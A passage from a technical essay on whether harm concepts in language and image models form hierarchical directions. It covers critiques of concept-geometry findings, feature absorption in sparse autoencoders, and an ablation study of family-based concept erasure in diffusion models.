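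Suppose we want a vector $\ell$ for "animal" that makes animal words more likely when we add it to $h$. It should not favour one animal over another. Adding $\ell$ changes the log odds of "dog" against "tiger" by

$$\ell \cdot \big(g(\text{dog}) - g(\text{tiger})\big)$$

so this product has to be zero. The direction for the broad category must therefore be perpendicular to the difference between its members. Park and colleagues derive the same relation for subcategories, and they also show that the animal vector is perpendicular to the mammal vector minus the animal vector.

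In a two-dimensional example, "animal" could be (2, 0), "mammal" (2, 1) and "bird" (2, −1). The difference between mammal and bird is (0, 2), and its dot product with (2, 0) is zero. The first coordinate indicates that something is an animal, and the second distinguishes mammals from birds.

If harm had this geometry, a broad direction would be better for both detection and steering. Suppose "harmful" is (2, 0), "harmful, about weapons" is (2, 1) and "harmful, about fraud" is (2, −1). The first coordinate is then enough to detect both kinds of harm. Subtracting (2, 0) from a harmful weapons request leaves (0, 1), a harmless request about weapons, while subtracting the narrow vector (2, 1) leaves (0, 0), which removes the topic too.

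Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that organizes words into a hierarchy from general to specific. The vectors they estimated for broad and narrow categories were close to perpendicular, as predicted.

### Objections to the geometry

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these right angles would appear almost regardless of what the model had learned. Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues apply a *whitening* transformation, which rescales the word vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. This tends to make the vectors perpendicular to one another, whatever they mean.

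In their example, a vocabulary has six words with perpendicular vectors of length 1. We call the first three "bleggs" and divide the bleggs into three made-up kinds, one word each. If the vector for "blegg" is the average of its three members, it is perpendicular to the difference between any two of them, although the category means nothing. (The published example uses the sum instead of the average, for which one of the relations fails, but the argument works with the average.)

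Real models have more words than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the vectors exactly perpendicular. But random vectors in $n$ dimensions have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt n$. For Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, that is about 0.02, so the vectors look perpendicular on a plot.

Golechha and colleagues reran the original code on categories of random objects and on a model with random, untrained word vectors, and found the same right angles in both cases. The vectors for joy and sadness were also nearly perpendicular, though one would expect them to point in opposite directions.

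This is a strong objection to treating right angles as evidence of a hierarchy, but it doesn't refute the other evidence. Park and colleagues also compared the similarities between their concept vectors with distances in WordNet, with a shuffled version as a control. High dimension alone would not make similarity match meaning.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) gives a simpler reason for such a match. Words that are close in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. Suppose a measure of co-occurrence gives each of four words a score of 1 with itself, 0.5 for the pairs bird/fish and flower/tree, and 0.1 for every other pair. The contrast between animals and plants then has a strength (an eigenvalue of the table of scores) of 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.3, while the contrast between bird and fish has a strength of 1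 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The main directions of variation therefore separate broad branches first and narrow ones later. Nava and Wyart prove this for regular trees in which the scores are positive and fall with distance. These directions are eigenvectors built from Haar wavelets on the tree, which are analogous to averages and differences of pixels. The predicted pattern appeared in both simple word vectors and Gemma 2B, so a language model can have this geometry without a special mechanism for hierarchies.

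"Harmful" is probably not a branch of such a tree. A question about deploying malware will share most of its vocabulary with one about analysing malware, and very little with a racist joke. If requests are grouped by word statistics, harmful ones should be scattered across many topics, next to harmless ones. That fits Schwarz's finding that probes trained on easy examples wrongly flagged most harmless requests on the same topics.

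Park and colleagues' theory also covers only single words at the last layer, while harm usually depends on a whole request. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied longer names in the middle layers. For pairs such as Tokyo and Japan, they learned a linear map from the narrow concept's activations to the broader concept's activations. They used the map to find a direction for each broader concept, then tested whether that direction could identify and change the concept.

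On Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent category 75% of the time. Swapping one parent's direction for another's made the new parent more likely than the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random directions. But even with ordinary categories, a broad concept can be easy to detect and hard to steer. On Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the parents of plants, animals and other organisms 80% of the time, but steering with them changed the parent only 12% of the time.

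The study's five subject areas also occupied different parts of activation space, though the concepts were arranged similarly within each. If kinds of harm are separated in the same way, a direction learned from weapons requests may transfer poorly to fraud requests.

### Splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders can find concepts without labels, and researchers have also used them to edit image generators at chosen denoising steps. The size of the dictionary affects how broad the concepts are. A small dictionary may have one feature for weapons, while a larger one may have separate features for guns, knives and explosives. Researchers call this *feature splitting*.

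A larger dictionary splits content into narrower features, which can damage the broad feature even though the narrower ones might seem cleaner for safety. Suppose the activation for a gun is (2, 1), where (2, 0) stands for "weapon" and (0, 1) for what is special about guns. A dictionary could rebuild it from two features, "weapon" and "gun detail", or from a single "gun" feature with the vector (2, 1). Both are equally exact, but the second uses only one active feature and leaves "weapon" inactive. Because training rewards using few features, the dictionary tends to learn the second version.

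The "weapon" feature then stays active for knives but switches off for guns. Chanin and colleagues (2024) named this *absorption* in *A is for Absorption*, after finding features for a word's first letter that failed to respond to particular words. In a safety filter, a detector that reads the "weapon" feature would miss guns, and an edit that switches the feature off would leave them in place. Checking only the examples that activate the feature would not reveal the problem, because all of them would be weapons.

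Nested or *Matryoshka* dictionaries, which Bussmann and colleagues described in 2025, discourage this. During training, the first few features have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{m} \big\|x - \hat x_{1..m}\big\|^2$$

Here $\hat x_{1..m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. Suppose "weapon" is the only feature in the smallest group. If it is active for a gun, the reconstruction is (2, 0) and the squared error is 1. If it is inactive, the reconstruction is (0, 0) and the error is 5. Training now favors keeping the broad feature active for guns and leaving the detail to a later feature.

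In *SAEBench* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues compared many kinds of sparse autoencoder. Nested dictionaries did slightly worse on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity but were much better at keeping concepts apart, and this advantage grew with scale. A larger dictionary therefore doesn't necessarily separate concepts better, and its training method matters. But the benchmark's absorption test uses the first letters of words, so it is only indirect evidence about harm.

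One could test this directly by training ordinary and nested dictionaries of several sizes on the same activations, then counting the harmful requests that each dictionary's best "weapons" feature misses and the harmless questions about weapons that it flags. As dictionary size increases, false alarms should fall if splitting makes safety features cleaner, and missed requests should rise if absorption cancels the benefit.

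### Detecting broadly and steering narrowly

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses harm concepts of different breadth for detection and steering. Its method, EBSG, detects each kind of harm with one broad vector. For violence, this vector is the average of the text embeddings for "violence", "bloody scene", "weapon" and "fight". Steering starts once the user's prompt pushes the image in nearly the same direction as this vector would.

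The steering uses narrower groups called *families*. Violence has four, for blood, weapon attacks, physical combat and distress. Each family comes with safe alternatives, such as a clean scene for blood and a handshake for a knife attack. Attention maps assign each location in the picture to the family that matches it best. EBSG then changes the predicted noise $\hat\eta$ to

$$\hat\eta + s\sum_f M_f\,(d_f^{\text{safe}} - d_f^{\text{harm}})$$

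where $M_f$ is the map for family $f$, $s$ is the strength, and the two $d_f$ are the pushes toward that family's safe and harmful versions.

A simple example shows how the average of two harm concepts could be useful for detection but poor for editing. Suppose blood is (3, 0) and weapons are (0, 3), with nothing in common. Their average is (1.5, 1.5). Its dot product with either one is 4.5, and with a harmless image at (0, 0) it is 0, so the average detects both. But subtracting the average from blood gives (1.5, −1.5), which keeps half the blood and adds a negative weapons component. Subtracting it twice removes the blood but gives (0, −3), which is as far from the harmless image as blood was. Subtracting blood's own vector gives (0, 0). The average edits poorly here because the two concepts share no harm direction, unlike in the geometry of Park and colleagues.

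The researchers tested this by pooling all the families of a concept into one. They used 60 I2P prompts from each of the seven categories on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A vision-language model gave each image one of four labels, and agreed with human judgments 83% of the time:

| Label | Separate families | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 57.4% | 53.8% |
| Partial violation | 16.2% | 13.8% |
| Full violation | 12.1% | 12.6% |
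| Not relevant | 14.3% | 19.8% |

The paper adds the first two rows to get a safety rate, which falls from 73.6% to 67.6% with pooling. Of the 420 images, pooling produced only two more full violations but 23 more irrelevant images, as one would expect if a broad push mostly causes over-correction. The safety rate fell most for self-harm, by 11.6 points, and didn't change for sexual content.

The comparison is weaker because the pooled version kept strengths and thresholds chosen for separate families. Replacing those tuned settings with one shared set lowered the full method's safety rate by 7.6 points, more than pooling did, so a pooled version with its own tuning might close much of the gap. Pooling also changes the attention maps and replaces several safe alternatives with one, so its effect may not come from the steering direction alone.

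The "not relevant" label is also an imperfect measure of over-correction, because it covers both ruined images and coherent ones with no content from the category. For illegal activity, even the full method's images got this label 38% of the time. The test also doesn't measure whether the harmless parts of the user's scene remained.

Separate families did better than pooling even when their keywords were chosen less carefully. The safety rate was 71.0% when each family's name was its only harmful keyword, and 69.8% with unedited keywords written by a language model. The division into families may therefore matter more than the exact wording, though with 420 images these differences are close to the sampling error.

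The case for broad detection is much weaker because none of the ablations tests narrow detection. Removing the detection stage, so that EBSG steers at every step, lowered the safety rate to 63.8% and made images match ordinary captions less well. This supports waiting for a signal before steering, but a detector that fires when any one family passes a threshold might do as well or better. The researchers argue that a broad vector is more sensitive to harm in general, which is plausible but untested.

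How broad a steering target should be may also depend on what should replace the harmful content. A refusal suits almost any harmful request, so one direction could be enough for a language model that only has to decline. An image generator that has to keep the scene must replace different harms with different things, such as clothes in one case and a handshake in another. This could explain why a single direction worked fairly well on Llama while pooling hurt EBSG. However, Shah and colleagues don't report how many of the steered answers were refusals.

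The right narrow target can also change during generation. In EBSG's test of a prompt about a nude woman covered in blood, some locations matched both sexual and violent families. At step 10 of 50, 98.5% of these locations went to the sexual families, but by step 20, 72% went to the violent ones. An edit that fixed its target at step 10 would not have targeted most of the blood, though a single prompt can't establish a general order.
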